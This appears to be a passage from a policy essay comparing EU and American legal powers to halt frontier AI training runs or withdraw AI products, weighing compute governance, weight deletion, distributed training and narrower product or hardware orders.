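Suppose a developer is three days into a run on 100,000 H100 chips, and one of its engineers warns the authorities that the model will be able to automate AI research. The Commission may know about the run from the developer's notification but probably has no power to stop it. Even if the Act applied, the developer would normally have ten working days to comment before the Commission requested a measure under Article 93 (the 21-day minimum applies only to fines). In those two weeks the run could complete another 6 × 10^25 operations, six times the EU threshold for systemic risk.

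Under the Center for AI Policy's bill, officials would start with much more information, including where the model was being trained and perhaps some test results. As Mowshowitz describes it, anyone training a "medium-concern" model, initially one that uses at least 10^24 operations, would have to register the plan in advance, including the location and any cloud services. The developer would then have to test the model every month and stop if it scored 80% on any of a set of benchmarks. Monthly tests are too infrequent for the run in this example, though, because it would pass 10^26 operations in less than a month.

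Officials would have little evidence under either approach. Barnett writes that nobody knows what capabilities a system will have before it has been trained, so officials would be acting on a forecast and would sometimes be wrong. At the rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour used earlier, leaving 100,000 chips idle costs $6 million a day. That is a small price for preventing a disaster, but high enough that the government would want more than one engineer's opinion before extending the halt for months.

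Stopping the run does not delete the model. Developers save copies throughout training and spread the weights over many chips, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A developer could resume from a saved copy in a country where the order has no force. Seizing the weights would make resuming harder, but officials could never be certain they had found every copy.

### Public weights that have already spread

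If anyone can download the dangerous model, the Commission can ask the developer to remove the official files, and national authorities can act against businesses that use the model in unlawful products. The American model bill goes further, because anyone holding the weights of a high-concern model would need a permit. Keeping a copy without one could then be unlawful even for someone who never sold anything. Investigators would have a reason to act against a private user, but they would still have to find that person.

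Hardware is little help with the search. According to Barnett, the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A model that needed 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. An authority could therefore halt every large data centre in the country without stopping a small group of criminals with a single server.

Preventing the release is far more promising. Under the bill, reviewers deciding on a permit for an open model would have to consider the benefits of open development, but also that the model might be "difficult or impossible to remove from the market" if it later proved dangerous. Mowshowitz doubts that any high-concern model with public weights could meet the bill's other criteria, such as a plan to monitor the model and shut it down. The EU has no permit stage, so the Commission would need at least an apparent breach to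 block the release.

### Why act on chips?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), the best-known case for using hardware to govern AI, argues that chips are detectable, that an owner or a government can exclude people from using them, and that very few companies can make them. Chips are much easier to control than datasets and algorithms, which can be in many places at once, because each chip is in one place and stops working without power.

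More recent work supports much of this for the largest projects. Rahman (2026) writes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that data centres big enough for frontier training use too much electricity and space to be hidden. Barnett finds that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power, and that a few factories make virtually all the best chips.

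Most AI chips are also in American data centres, so a power to order a halt would be much more useful to the US than to the EU. If the EU copied the American model bill word for word, it could stop only training runs that developers had chosen to do in Europe, and developers could move later runs elsewhere.

Officials can locate a data centre without knowing what its chips are doing. Barnett says that tools for distinguishing training from ordinary use have not advanced far beyond prototypes. If officials cannot trust the monitoring, their last resort is to switch the chips off or disconnect them, which also stops harmless work. Barnett also recommends restricting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and steering them towards cloud services, so that the chips stay in large, trackable data centres. This would make the chips easier to find, but shutting down a data centre could then disrupt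 more unrelated users.

### Training with fewer chips, or in more places

The most serious long-term objection is that developers keep needing less computing to reach the same ability. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. For a training run that takes 100,000 chips today, the number needed to reach the same ability in the same time would fall as follows.

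| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33,000 chips | 11,000 chips | 1,200 chips |
| 60 times | 1,700 chips | 28 chips | Less than one chip |

The trend in the second row is probably too extreme to continue for four years, but even under the first, a dangerous ability that now needs a giant data centre would by then need only a fairly ordinary one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Sastry and colleagues as accepting that training to a given level becomes "somewhat less governable" each year.

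How much this matters depends on the type of danger. Powers over hardware may stay useful for a long time against whatever the most advanced model can do, because the leading developers will probably keep using the largest clusters. Against a fixed ability, such as designing a pathogen, those powers get weaker every year after the first model acquires that ability.

Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that thresholds based on training do not capture this. Officials could instead look for the many chips that heavy use requires, and Barnett accepts that dangerous amounts of such use may be feasible only on large clusters. But *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that the computing pattern officials learn to recognise this year will shrink as methods improve, so a detector built around it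 could later miss an equally capable model.

Training across many small sites is a more immediate way around a facility-level power. Rahman's simulations suggest that a developer could pass the EU's threshold this way using ordinary internet connections, at about three times the cost of using one site. The figures are uncertain because the simulations go far beyond what anyone has published. The largest real run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the EU threshold. Still, the broad finding is believable. Rahman and Barnett both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to limit AI training, so the finding is a concession on Rahman's part.

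Rahman still thinks hardware control can help, and recommends tracking chips, limiting the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters, and rewarding whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could be particularly effective because a secret project has to keep its staff quiet for as long as it runs. In the emergencies described above, scattered training would matter less than Rahman's figures suggest. A well-known company has little reason to pay three times as much to hide from a halt order that may never come, and the government could send the order directly to the company, wherever its chips were.

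### Why act on products?

One argument for product-level powers is that these objections hardly affect them. If a chatbot helps people attack a power grid, a withdrawal order works the same way whether the developer trained the model on 100 chips or 100,000, in one building or fifty. The EU does use training compute to classify models, but the Commission can also designate a capable model that falls below the threshold.

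Officials also know more about a product than about a training run. They can test it, read complaints from users and ask for the smallest change that would make it safe. The American bills aimed at models would give officials similar options. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Kill Switch Act, an order could suspend a single account or pattern of use. The company would have to tell affected users about the order and preserve the model's weights, which would let investigators find out what went wrong and let the company restore a repaired service.

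A precise power is also easier to use. Barnett expects society to become more dependent on AI, which would make restricting it politically harder. A president might hesitate for days before halting a data centre that hospitals and banks rely on, but would find it much easier to switch off a single chatbot feature. A narrow power could therefore be faster in practice than a broad one that officials are afraid to use.

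A product order has force only against someone with something to lose in the market. A developer with millions of European subscribers has a lot to lose, a foreign laboratory that gives its weights away has much less, and a criminal with a downloaded copy has nothing. A developer that keeps its best model for its own research has no sales of that model to protect. Barnett worries most about this use, because a model that automates AI research could quickly produce more dangerous successors. A facility halt would work against that developer on the first day, even if it never planned to sell anything.

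A narrower hardware order could avoid some of the harm to bystanders. The government could tell a data centre's operator to disconnect one customer's machines or reduce the computing power available to one model. This would be almost as quick as shutting down the whole data centre, and other customers' systems, such as a hospital's records, would keep working. But the operator would have to know which machines belong to which customer and be able to isolate them at short notice. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to prepare for this, but the AI Act has no similar requirement for data centres.
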